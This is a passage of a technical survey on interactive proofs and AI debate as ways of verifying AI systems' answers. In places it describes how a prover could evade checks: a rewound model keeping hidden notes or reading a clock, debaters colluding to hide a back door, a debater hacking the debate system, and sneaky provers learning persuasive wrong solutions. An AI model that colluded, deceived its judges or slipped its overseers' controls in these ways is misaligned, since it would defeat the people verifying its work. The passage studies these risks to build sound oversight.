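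The verifier became faster than direct evaluation at about seven million views. This comparison disfavors the protocol because Guan and colleagues had computed the network's guesses in advance, so each query was a table lookup taking a fraction of a nanosecond. If each query took a person one minute, direct evaluation at the largest size would take more than 127 years of uninterrupted judging, while the verifier would need 80 minutes.

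The test shows how much work the protocol takes, but the verifier didn't need a prover for this task. As Guan and colleagues point out, it could have estimated the majority by looking at about as many random views itself. A prover becomes useful when the program processes the answers further or uses them to choose its next questions, and the test program did neither. The researchers also picked images for which the vote was fairly clear, so the results don't show how often real tasks are robust.

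Their other experiment, in which rewinding roughly halved the proving time compared with Flock, involved no oracle. The prover avoided the work of making commitments and computed some of the encoding only when the verifier asked for it. Because a prover under the verifier's control can't retry in private, Guan and colleagues also accepted a lower level of security, with an error of about 2<sup>−42</sup>, and used smaller numbers.

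### Is human judgment robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes. If one mistaken answer could change the output, they say, the output wouldn't mean much. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several experts the same question and taking the majority answer.

That works for tasks that average many opinions, such as deciding whether readers generally prefer one draft to another. It doesn't work well for their own example, in which every passage of the contract has to be correct. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and exactly one is unacceptable. The right verdict is "reject", but changing the answer about that clause changes the verdict to "accept".

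Suppose the program puts each question to nine experts. A dishonest prover has to falsify five answers instead of one, but the total number of answers has risen from 1,000 to 9,000. The task tolerates only four false answers in 9,000, or about 0.04%. The verifier would have to put 4,500 questions to the experts and would still have up to a 14% chance of missing the lie. Asking one expert about every clause would take only 1,000 questions. Adding more experts wouldn't help, because the prover would still only have to falsify a little over half the answers about one clause.

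The program could instead accept any contract in which at least 99% of the clauses are acceptable, but a single bad clause can ruin a company. Robustness therefore suits tasks in which small faults add up, but is a poor fit when the verifier is looking for one serious flaw. Many of the errors people most want to catch in an AI system's work are single serious flaws, such as a hidden back door in a large program.

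Redundancy also doesn't correct mistakes that the experts share. If all nine overlook the same problem, the oracle's answer is wrong, and the protocol confirms a verdict based on that answer.

### Can the prover predict the expert?

In the theorems, the prover can query the oracle too. In the digit test, the prover looked up all 67 million answers. If the oracle is a human expert, an honest prover can't ask millions of questions either, so it has to predict what the expert would say.

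The protocols reject if any spot check fails. A model that predicts the expert's answer correctly 99% of the time would pass all 76 checks only 47% of the time, even though a 1% error rate wouldn't affect a robust verdict. An expert who sometimes gives different answers to the same question would cause the same problem.

A more tolerant verifier could fix this. If it allowed up to seven mismatches in 76 checks, that model would almost always pass, while a prover that got 31% of its answers wrong would pass less than once in 100,000 attempts. This error rate is far higher than the 2<sup>−40</sup> in the digit test, but low enough for many purposes. The model would still have to predict the expert well on the questions the program actually asks, including unusual ones.

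### Can anyone write the program?

Both constructions also require the verifier to have a description of the computation being checked. Guan and colleagues give the example of a language model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. To use their protocol, someone has to specify which questions to ask the expert and how to turn the answers into a verdict.

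To check 300 pages against 50 laws, a simple program would ask 15,000 questions, one per page per law. But an invoice on page 12 may be incriminating only together with an e-mail on page 250. Asking about every pair of pages takes more than 2.2 million questions, which a prover might manage, but would still miss a violation that shows up only across three pages. The protocol would confirm that either program had run correctly, even if the program had missed a violation.

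An AI system is most useful for tasks whose computation nobody knows how to describe as a program. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem whether a verifier could check a task without such a description.

### Does the prover keep notes?

A rewindable proof is sound only if restoring the prover to a saved state erases everything it has learned since. Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee fails if the prover has storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. In the example with three entries, one bit of such storage is enough to break the guarantee. If the prover can mark a file after first answering "yes", it can find the mark after being rewound and answer "no".

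A model that only receives and returns text can be easy to restore. An AI agent may also have files, internet access and other agents to talk to, and the verifier would have to restore or cut off all of these. The prover could even use a clock to work out which question came first. In both experiments, the prover was ordinary software that followed the protocol, so neither tested whether a capable model could find a way to pass itself a message.

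The verifier also needs control of the machine. A company that trains its own model has this control, and trusted hardware could provide it in other cases. A customer who uses a model over the internet can't restore its state and would have to trust the provider to do so.

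## What does a second prover add, and what must be assumed about it?

Questioning two provers gives a verifier the same advantage as being able to rewind a single prover, provided the two can't communicate while the verifier questions them.

Suppose two provers claim that some setting of x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> satisfies the clauses "x<sub>1</sub> or x<sub>2</sub>", "not x<sub>1</sub>" and "not x<sub>2</sub>". No setting satisfies all three. The verifier picks a clause at random, asks the first prover for the values of its variables, and rejects if those values don't satisfy the clause. It then picks one of those variables and asks the second prover for its value. The second prover doesn't know which clause the verifier picked, so it has to answer from one fixed setting, which violates at least one clause. The verifier picks that clause one time in three. To satisfy it, the first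 prover must contradict the second on at least one variable. The verifier asks about that variable at least half the time, so it catches the provers at least one time in six. A single prover that heard both questions could always give consistent answers.

The provers may plan their answers together in full detail beforehand. The verifier only has to keep them from communicating during the questioning. Michael Ben-Or and three co-authors introduced such proofs in 1988, and Babai, Fortnow and Lund soon proved that they cover exactly NEXP, the problems whose written proofs can be exponentially long. In 2020, Zhengfeng Ji and four co-authors showed that if the provers also share entangled quantum particles, a polynomial-time verifier can check a "yes" answer to any problem whose "yes" answers a computer with unlimited time could confirm, such as whether a program ever stops. The proofs of both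 results, like that of Shamir's theorem, encode the problem in polynomials, so neither result carries over to an arbitrary oracle.

### Paying a team

In *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, Chen and colleagues pay isolated provers as a team. The provers split the total payment in fixed shares, so each wants the total to be as large as possible.

The half-pay rule used earlier for NP problems also works when a team of provers answers an NEXP question. A wrong "yes" or a wrong "no" lowers the team's expected pay, so the verifier can rely on either answer from a paid team. Unpaid provers can prove only the "yes" answers unless NEXP = coNEXP, which most theorists doubt.

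The reward gap determines which problems the team can help the verifier solve. With a constant gap, these are the problems that a polynomial-time computer could solve by asking a fixed number of NEXP questions in one batch. If the gap may shrink polynomially, the batch can contain polynomially many questions. Two provers are always enough, and they need only three rounds: they give their answer, the verifier asks questions, and they reply.

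In 2019, the same three researchers analysed provers that each maximise their own payment rather than a shared one, as contractors who don't know each other usually do. With a polynomial gap, these provers cover the problems that a polynomial-time computer could solve by asking NEXP questions one at a time, choosing each based on the earlier answers.

### Two provers who want opposite things

In a *refereed game*, one prover argues for "yes" and the other for "no". As Chen and colleagues recount, Ashok Chandra and Larry Stockmeyer showed that such games cover PSPACE when both provers see everything. In 1997, Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian showed that if the referee can question each prover privately, games with polynomially many rounds reach exactly EXP, the problems a computer can solve in exponential time.

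*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems with a zero-sum game of this kind. Two models state their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information.

The theory replaces the conversation with the formula game used earlier to explain PSPACE. In one example, the statement is that for every x<sub>3</sub> there are an x<sub>1</sub> and an x<sub>2</sub> that make "(x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>) or x<sub>3</sub>" true. Alice defends the statement and sets the "there are" variables, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, while Bob attacks it and sets the "for every" variable, x<sub>3</sub>. Bob moves first. He sets x<sub>3</sub> to 0, because setting it to 1 would make the formula true whatever Alice chose. Alice then sets x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>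 to 1. The judge evaluates the formula for these values, finds it true, and declares Alice the winner.

Every PSPACE problem translates into such a game, and the side that is right can always win, so a debate between perfect players gives the right answer. One move is enough for problems in NP, two moves for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and each further move adds a level.

The judge evaluates the formula only at true/false values. If part of the formula is an expert's opinion of a contract, the judge shows the expert the one contract that Alice chose. The result therefore holds with any oracle, which is not true of sum-check.

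### From a thousand letters to one sentence

Suppose a company that makes kettles has 1,024 customer letters and wants to know how many complain about safety. Deciding whether a letter counts takes human judgment. The right number is 310, but Alice claims 311.

1. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the pile. She says 160 and 151.
2. Bob has read the letters too. He knows that the second half contains only 150 complaints, so he challenges that number.
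3. Alice divides the 151 into 80 and 71. Bob challenges the 71, and they continue in this way.
4. After ten divisions, they disagree about one letter. It reads, "The handle gets warm, which is lovely on cold mornings." Alice has to maintain that this is a safety complaint.
5. The judge reads the letter and decides against her.

The judge has checked ten additions and read one letter. If Alice had given the right total and split it correctly, every challenge would have ended at a letter she had described correctly. Irving and his co-authors use the same halving to count prime numbers, and a referee settles a dispute between two servers in a similar way.

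A lie about one letter can change a count, and random spot checks on a single prover would probably miss it. In the debate, Bob tells the judge where to look.

### How much human judgment does a debate need?

The PSPACE theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, and a debater may have to search exponentially many lines of play to play perfectly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater does little more work than the task itself requires, and wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

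In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her work, and Bob either names a step he says is wrong or accepts them all. The judge checks only the step Bob names, so the number of questions for the human expert doesn't grow with the length of the work. For a contract with 1,000 clauses, one of them unacceptable, Bob names the bad clause and the expert reads it. The single-prover scheme with nine experts per clause needed 4,500 answers for the same contract and could still miss the lie.

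The judge doesn't have to read Alice's whole text either. It can ask a separate copy of Alice for any entry, or delete the earlier messages from the model's context before asking. This is called *cross-examination*, and it works for the same reason as rewinding.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge must read. For a circuit with 1.7 billion gates, Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob uses 31 bits to name one whose value is wrong. The judge reads those 31 bits and three more, for the gate's output and its two inputs. The paper proves that, for any problem an efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge must read need grow no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. This count leaves out the time a person takes to understand what the bits mean.

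Human judges also disagree. The 2023 paper has a separate protocol for this, and illustrates it with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates a three-quarters chance that a human rater would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects to her estimate, the judge polls raters, and Alice wins if close to three quarters of them find a clear flaw.

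The number of raters grows with *K*² and doesn't depend on the length of the review. Here *K* measures how much an error in the predicted judgments can affect the conclusion. If every prediction is off by at most one percentage point, the chance of reaching a given conclusion changes by less than *K* points. But the constants in the published protocol are so large that even with *K* = 1, it tests Alice's figure to within 1/600 and requires millions of judgments on the disputed question. Anyone using it would have to accept a much coarser test.

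Alice must also write out an argument that a person could check from beginning to end, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a very capable AI system may do feasible computations for which no such argument of manageable length exists.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Debaters could avoid writing everything out by going into detail only where they disagree, as Alice and Bob did with the letters. Their method worked because Bob knew which half of the pile contained the error. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges in *Debate update* (2020) and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem and had no fix for it.

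The standard example uses a number N that is the product of two 300-digit primes. Alice claims that N is prime. Both debaters know from a fast random test that she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. Alice argues that no integer from 2 up to the square root of N divides N. She splits this range into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a divisor.

One of the ten claims is false, but Bob would have to factor N to find out which, and no published method can factor a number this large. So he guesses, and nine times out of ten he is wrong. Alice then splits the part he chose into ten again. After about 300 rounds they reach a single number, and the judge confirms that it doesn't divide N. Bob's chance of reaching the one real divisor is about 1 in 10<sup>300</sup>.

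The judge can't solve this by rejecting every argument in which Bob finds no flaw, because if N were prime, Alice could present the same argument and every part of it would be true.

This doesn't contradict the PSPACE theorem, because Bob would factor N and win if he had unlimited computing power. Doubly efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out all the divisions, which she can't do. But this also rules out honest arguments that are too long to write out.

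### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob an easier job. He only has to state how likely each claim is to be true, instead of finding the flaw, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong. Alice is now the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states a probability that the claim is true. Alice gets a small payment if a random draw from Bob's probability agrees with her answer.
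2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few smaller ones.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. A trusted source of randomness uses Bob's probabilities to draw "true" or "false" for each smaller claim. The protocol works out what these answers imply for the larger claim. On average, Alice gains if Bob's earlier figure was off in the direction she named, and loses if it was off in the other direction. Bob's payment is the opposite of hers.
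5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it with higher stakes.
6. When a claim is simple enough, the human judge's verdict replaces the random draw.

In the prime example, Bob puts the chance that N is prime at practically zero. He says that exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim therefore has a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with his view that they can't all be true. If Alice splits one of the ten parts further, he gives each new part a 1% chance of containing the divisor. Alice knows no more than he does about where the divisor is, so she can't tell which of his figures to bet against. She earns almost nothing, and Bob never has to find the divisor.

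Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy of Alice's, there is an estimator whose probabilities she can't distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions.

### Arguments that hang by a thread

The protocol protects Bob, but it also leaves some honest arguments with almost no reward. Suppose N is prime and Bob is the dishonest one. He can say what he said before. All ten of Alice's claims are true, and he gives each a 90% chance, so he is off by ten percentage points on each. In the next round he is off by one point, and by the end his error is about 1 in 10<sup>300</sup>, so Alice gets almost no reward for being right.

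An honest prover therefore needs a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion is unlikely to change when each smaller claim has a small chance of being wrong. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each smaller claim has the wrong truth value with probability at most ε.

Suppose a claim rests on three pieces of evidence, all sound. If the claim needs only two sound pieces, the conclusion changes only when at least two are misjudged. The expected number of misjudged pieces is at most 3ε, so this happens with probability at most 3ε/2, and ρ is 1.5. If the claim needs all three, a single misjudgment changes the conclusion, and ρ is 3.

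For an argument with *d* levels, the protocol guarantees the honest prover an average payoff of at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>. With ten levels, this minimum is about 1/86 if two of three pieces are always enough, and 1/177,147 if every claim needs all three. As in the rational proofs, a gap that small gives the prover very little reason to tell the truth.

If an argument is unstable, the protocol fails to reward the honest prover but doesn't help a dishonest one, which is the safer way to fail. The original proof defined stability incorrectly, and its main theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and co-wrote the July 2026 revision.

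The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, possibly far more. For *q* smaller claims at each step, the proven bound on its computing power includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup> and grows with the square of the precision that Bob's probabilities need. With three claims per step, ten levels, ρ = 1.5 and an error of a tenth of the honest prover's payoff, the bound is more than 100 billion times the prover's effort, even without its constants and the length of the question. This is only an upper limit, and nobody has shown how much a real estimator would need.

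*Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), includes many gaps in this protocol. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the algorithm that constructs it takes exponential time. AISI suspects this is unavoidable. Training might find a good estimator anyway, but no theorem guarantees it.

Other gaps concern the arguments. AISI expects most real arguments to have at least one unstable step, such as the interpretation of the question, and considers it unrealistic to assume that the estimator knows which steps are unstable. Three pieces of evidence are also much weaker than they look if they all come from the same source, and it can be hard to tell whether they do. If the prover can't establish any answer to a question, the theorems don't restrict what the debate may produce. AISI would like a guarantee that the model then at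 least gives its honest best guess.

### Can the verifier count on one honest side?

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes the two models have equal ability and proper incentives to argue against each other, and that one of them tells the truth. They find the last assumption especially worrying.

Defenders reply that nobody has to appoint an honest debater. Each side may defend any answer, and both may defend the same one. If Alice lies, Bob can win by exposing her, so training should teach both that lying loses. Irving and colleagues base this on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say only experiments can show whether that is true in a particular setting.

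The critics are right that a verifier can't assume honesty. Assuming honesty means predicting that training will produce it, and that prediction fails in the argument about the 600-digit number. The defenders have a proof for a narrower set of tasks, those where the honest side can write out or check a complete argument that a person could follow.

In some versions of debate, equal ability matters less than the critics suggest. In doubly efficient debate, the honest side beats an opponent of any strength, as long as the honest side can do the task itself and predict the expert's answers. In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover with a stable argument also succeeds against any estimator, but an honest estimator needs more computing power than a dishonest prover. The original version of debate needs well-matched players. Irving and his co-authors suggest using two copies of the same model,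 and playing each debate twice with the sides swapped to correct for any advantage of speaking first.

### What if both provers want the same thing?

Isolated provers may agree on a strategy before the questioning starts, but the verifier must assume that they can't communicate during it. Debaters can hear each other, but the judge must assume that their interests are opposed.

The payments alone give them no reason to cooperate, because anything one gains the other loses. This changes if both care about something outside the game. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and both models value a hidden back door in the company's software at 5. Alice has written the back door into her code. Bob would gain 2 by exposing it, since his loss would become a win, but he would lose the 5, so he keeps quiet and the judge sees a debate in which Bob reports no problem.

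Two copies of one model are equally capable but likely to share any such goal. Two models from different developers may be less likely to share one, but one model may be much stronger than the other.

Irving and his co-authors considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but concluded that this would make matters worse, because the judge has no separate test of honesty and the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies. They also mention that one debater, Alice, might hack the system that runs the debate so that both sides win forever. The other debater, Bob, could win by reporting the attempt, but he would have to prefer an ordinary win to the permanent one Alice is offering.

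### How close to perfect is close enough?

Training doesn't produce perfect players. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters close to the optimum will still try to be honest, but concede that this is "far from a solid argument". They describe how both debaters could learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while.

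In the example with ten levels and ρ = 1.5, the theorem for prover-estimator debate guarantees right answers more than 95% of the time if two conditions hold. Each player must come within about 1/8,650 of its best possible payoff, on a scale where the last round is worth up to 1, and the prover must know a stable argument for all but about one in 8,650 questions. Debate might also work under weaker conditions, but it is hard to confirm that a training run has met these.

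The judge's mistakes also do more damage in a debate than in a spot check. If the judge misreads one letter in a hundred, a check of a random letter goes wrong 1% of the time. In a debate, the players choose the letter, so Alice can make her false claim about one she expects the judge to misread. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open which tasks a debate can settle when the expert is wrong about some questions.

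The table compares debate with the single-prover methods for tasks that rely on human judgment. Here ε is the fraction of false answers that a task can tolerate.

| Method | What the verifier assumes about the provers | Human judgments | Tasks that it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prover with spot checks | Nothing, or that it can't break a hash function | At least about 1/ε | Robust ones |
| One prover that the verifier rewinds | It keeps no record of earlier questions | About 1.8/ε per run | Robust ones |
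| Original debate | Opposed interests and perfect play | Enough to judge one line of argument | Any in PSPACE |
| Doubly efficient debate | The honest side can do the task and wants to win | A fixed number if the expert is consistent | Those with a complete argument that a person could check |
| Prover-estimator debate | Opposed interests, nearly perfect play and a stronger estimator | One per debate, but training takes many debates | Those with a stable argument |

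The contract with one unacceptable clause among 1,000 is not robust, so spot checks and rewinding don't help. An argument that goes through the clauses one by one is also unstable, so prover-estimator debate doesn't help much either. Doubly efficient debate can settle whether the contract is acceptable with a check of a single clause, provided that Bob can find the unacceptable one and would rather win the debate than let the contract through.

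## Have trained AI models been made to prove their answers?

An interactive proof is complete if some prover can convince the verifier of every true claim. A trained AI model may not be that prover, because it learns from examples and makes mistakes.

Researchers have tested what trained models can prove. In some experiments, people wrote the verifier and proved a soundness theorem, which limits how often it would accept a wrong answer. In others, the verifier was also a trained model and had no such theorem.

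### Proving a greatest common divisor

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers (the largest number that divides both) and to prove its answer. They call a model that proves its own answers *self-proving*.

Their verifier relies on Bézout's identity. If a number divides both inputs and is also a sum of multiples of them, it is their greatest common divisor. For 212 and 159, the model answers 53 and sends the numbers 1 and −1 as its proof. The verifier checks that 53 divides both inputs and that

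1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53.

A false answer always fails at least one of these checks. The answer 51 fails because 51 does not divide 212. The answer 1 divides both inputs, but it has no valid proof because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. The soundness error is zero, and the verifier needs no coin tosses.

The model had 6.3 million parameters and worked with numbers up to 10,000. Amit and colleagues tested it on 1,000 pairs that it had not seen in training:

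| Training method | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not trained to prove |
| Accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Accepted proofs, then feedback from the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Accepted proofs with worked steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

A rejection is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. In the second row, the verifier rejected 39.7% of the outputs, and about 97% of the rejected outputs had the right answer but a faulty proof.

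### Every input or the average input

Soundness is a property of the verifier. Bézout's identity holds for any two numbers, so the verifier catches every false answer, whoever the prover is. The ordinary model's 99.8% accuracy is an average, so a user who receives one answer can't tell whether it is one of the two in a thousand that are wrong.

A trained model's ability to prove its answers holds only on average over its inputs. Amit and colleagues call the proportion of inputs on which the model convinces the verifier its *verifiability*. If the verifiability is β and the soundness error is *s*, the model answers correctly on at least β − *s* of inputs. A model with 96% verifiability might still fail on every pair of some unusual type. The user would then get no proven answer for those pairs, but wouldn't accept a false one.

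### Learning from proofs and from verdicts

Amit and colleagues used two training methods. In one, *transcript learning*, the model learns to imitate conversations that ended with the verifier accepting. Someone has to supply these conversations, but if the honest prover is efficient, as in a doubly efficient proof, the trainer can run it to generate them.

Otherwise, the trainer can sometimes start with the solution and build the problem around it. Suppose the model has to learn to factor *p* − 1 for a large prime *p*, which is generally hard. The trainer can multiply 2, 3 and 7 to get 42, add 1, and check that 43 is prime. The trainer then has a prime *p* and already knows the factors of *p* − 1. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such examples may learn patterns in how they were generated instead of a general method.

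The best results came from adding worked steps to the examples. For 46 and 39, an extended version of Euclid's algorithm carries out a series of divisions and ends with

−11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = 1.

The trainers put the first few steps of this calculation before the final proof in the training examples. The trained models proved some answers that needed more steps than the examples showed.

The other method is *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*. The model writes an answer and a proof, and the trainer runs the verifier and updates the model's parameters only if the verifier accepts. This requires no example proofs, but the model must already succeed some of the time. The reinforcement learning run took more than a month on one graphics processor, while a run with worked steps took about 75 minutes.

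AI developers now widely use a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Amit and colleagues describe as an implementation of their own method. Developers often reward the model when its final answer matches a stored correct one. This can make the model more accurate, but a user with a new question has no stored answer to check against, so the training doesn't give the user a proof that the model's answer is correct.

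The experiment shows that a neural network can learn to produce proofs for a sound verifier, but not that it can help with a task the verifier couldn't do alone, because Euclid's algorithm finds greatest common divisors quickly without a prover. Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model to prove each ability.

### Frontier models as Merlin

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general-purpose models on harder problems, without training them for the task. Its benchmark, Merlin-Bench, has 100 cases. In each case, an AI agent has ten minutes to convince a verifier that a claim is true, and it may write and run code. The problems include proving that two graphs are not isomorphic. The chance that the verifier accepts a false claim is at most about one in eight million.

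Shu and colleagues ran two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, three times each. The table gives the average number of cases they passed:

| What the agent had to do | Cases | Sol | Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send one written proof | 36 | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| Answer several rounds of questions | 40 | 21.0 | 9.3 |
| Satisfy existing proof-checking software | 24 | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| All | 100 | 62.0 | 41.3 |

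Many failures had little to do with the mathematics. In eight of the 40 cases with several rounds, Sol found the right method but still failed, for example by mishandling the protocol. Practical advice, such as keeping a record of the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission, raised Terra's score on these cases from 9 to 14. An explanation of how each problem was built, with a strategy for solving it, raised the score to 22.

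The agents also depended heavily on running code. When Shu and colleagues took away Sol's other tools, its score on 18 of the problems that need only one written proof fell from 12 to 2.

Every claim in Merlin-Bench is true, so the benchmark measures completeness. The evidence that the agents couldn't have defended a false claim comes from the soundness theorems. The scores also depend on how Shu and colleagues chose the problems. They kept only those that Sol could solve when shown the hidden structure and a reference solution, and that at least one weaker model failed.

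### Mathematics that a computer checks

Lean is the clearest example of a fixed verifier used on problems people care about. The prover sends one message, a proof written as computer code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. The check is the same whether the author is a student or an AI system more capable than any mathematician.

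In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten open problems that an internal version of its model Astra had solved. Finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 in tokens at the prices OpenAI charged for Sol. The model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. Quartz (2026) reported that the code never used "sorry", the word that marks a gap in a Lean proof.

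Only about 42% of the main results in the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October had Lean proofs, by Techno-Science's count. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. If each group has one main result, about 156 had Lean proofs. OpenAI plans to add more, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

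The distinction matters because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant. A Lean proof is just as reliable if the model failed on a thousand other problems first. With ordinary written proofs, choosing the most convincing of many attempts can also select for the errors that are hardest to spot. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presented an earlier model's attempts at ten research problems, acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

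Lean certifies the formal statement, which may differ from the claim in the manuscript's title. For example, Lean's standard library defines 1/0 as 0 so that division always has a result. The statement "there is a number *x* such that 1/*x* = 0" therefore has a valid Lean proof, although it is false in ordinary arithmetic. Mathematicians who use Lean know this convention, but a long list of new definitions can hide a similar mismatch.

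A person who knows both Lean and the field has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This usually takes much less work than checking the proof, because it only requires reading the theorem and the definitions it uses. The comparison is especially important when the prover also writes the formal statement, as Astra did in August. For the October release, OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about how to publish the results. The panel has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the mathematicians who read the manuscripts have to make the comparison themselves.

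Lean also cannot verify how the model found a proof. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

### Training the verifier too

Nobody can write a program like Lean's kernel to check answers to most of the questions people ask an AI system. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), by Cem Anil and three co-authors, proposed training the verifier together with the prover. The verifier is rewarded for finding the right answer to a yes-or-no question, and the prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier of a particular answer, whether or not it is right.

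Anil and his co-authors proved that the outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose that 60% of claims are true and the prover's goal is to get all of them accepted. If the prover commits first, it can send the same message every time. The messages then give the verifier no information, so its best guess is always "true" and it accepts every false claim. If the verifier instead commits first to accepting only claims with a certain kind of evidence, the prover does best by supplying that evidence whenever it can. In an ordinary interactive proof, the verifier's rules are also fixed before the prover chooses how to respond.

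Anil and his co-authors hoped for protocols that, "if not mathematically sound", would at least make the verifier more reliable than it is alone. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) extended the approach to several provers and other forms of conversation. They tested it on a toy version of the graph isomorphism problem and, with language models as prover and verifier, on judging whether computer code is correct. In theory, some of these games have an *equilibrium* (a point where no player can gain by changing its strategy) that amounts to a valid proof system, but training may stop far from that point.

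A developer can test a trained verifier by freezing it and training new provers to fool it. If 1,000 independent attempts by one prover all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that this prover's success rate is below about 0.3%, but a stronger prover might succeed much more often. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likewise distinguishes methods that limit false acceptance for every prover strategy from those that limit only the average error over a set of tasks.

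A learned verifier can have a real soundness guarantee under strong assumptions. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives a method that starts with a finite list of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect:

1. The trainer shows all the candidates a set of correct solutions.
2. The trainer discards every candidate that rejects one of them.
3. The final verifier accepts a new solution only if all the remaining candidates accept it.

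The perfect candidate always survives, so the final verifier never accepts a faulty solution. With too few examples, though, it will reject many correct solutions. The number of examples the theorem requires grows in proportion to the number of candidates. If a verifier has just 100 yes-or-no settings, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> candidates. For a neural network, there would be far more, and nobody could be sure that they included a perfect verifier.

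### The cost of being easy to check

In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied prover-verifier games to grade-school mathematics problems. They trained a larger model to write solutions that would convince a smaller verifier of a right answer when it played a "helpful" role and a wrong answer when it played a "sneaky" one. They alternated this with training the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

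As training went on, human readers with limited time also became better at judging the helpful solutions, but they became worse at judging the sneaky ones, which had become more persuasive.

The helpful solutions were also correct less often. Kim and Lee (2026) recount in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the model reached 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for one trained only to get the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss the *legibility tax*.

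Kim and Lee tried to avoid this problem by splitting the prover's job. They first trained a seven-billion-parameter model to solve the problems, then trained a "translator" to rewrite each solution for a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, but the training rewarded it for making wrong answers less convincing.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model trained with roughly Kirchner's method scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee point out that this model could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its low score.

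Kim and Lee prove that at equilibrium the translator keeps the solver's answers and the verifier is sound. In the experiment, they trained for two rounds. The sneaky translator took longer to find convincing wrong solutions in the second, so the verifier had improved, but it could still be fooled. They didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check, so it remains open whether their method avoids the tax while keeping the benefit for human readers.

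### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate is meant for questions that no program can settle, so researchers usually test it by giving judges questions with known answers and counting how often the judges choose correctly.

Irving and colleagues ran the first such test in 2018, with the network that guesses a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the network, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The players were not trained, and chose their moves by searching through possible continuations of the game.

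Later experiments used questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models argue for opposing answers and quote from the story. A program confirmed that the quotations were genuine.

| Task | Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
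|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, four pixels | Small neural network | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| Digits, six pixels | Small neural network | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Stories | Language models | 48% | 76% |
| Stories | People | 60% | 88% |

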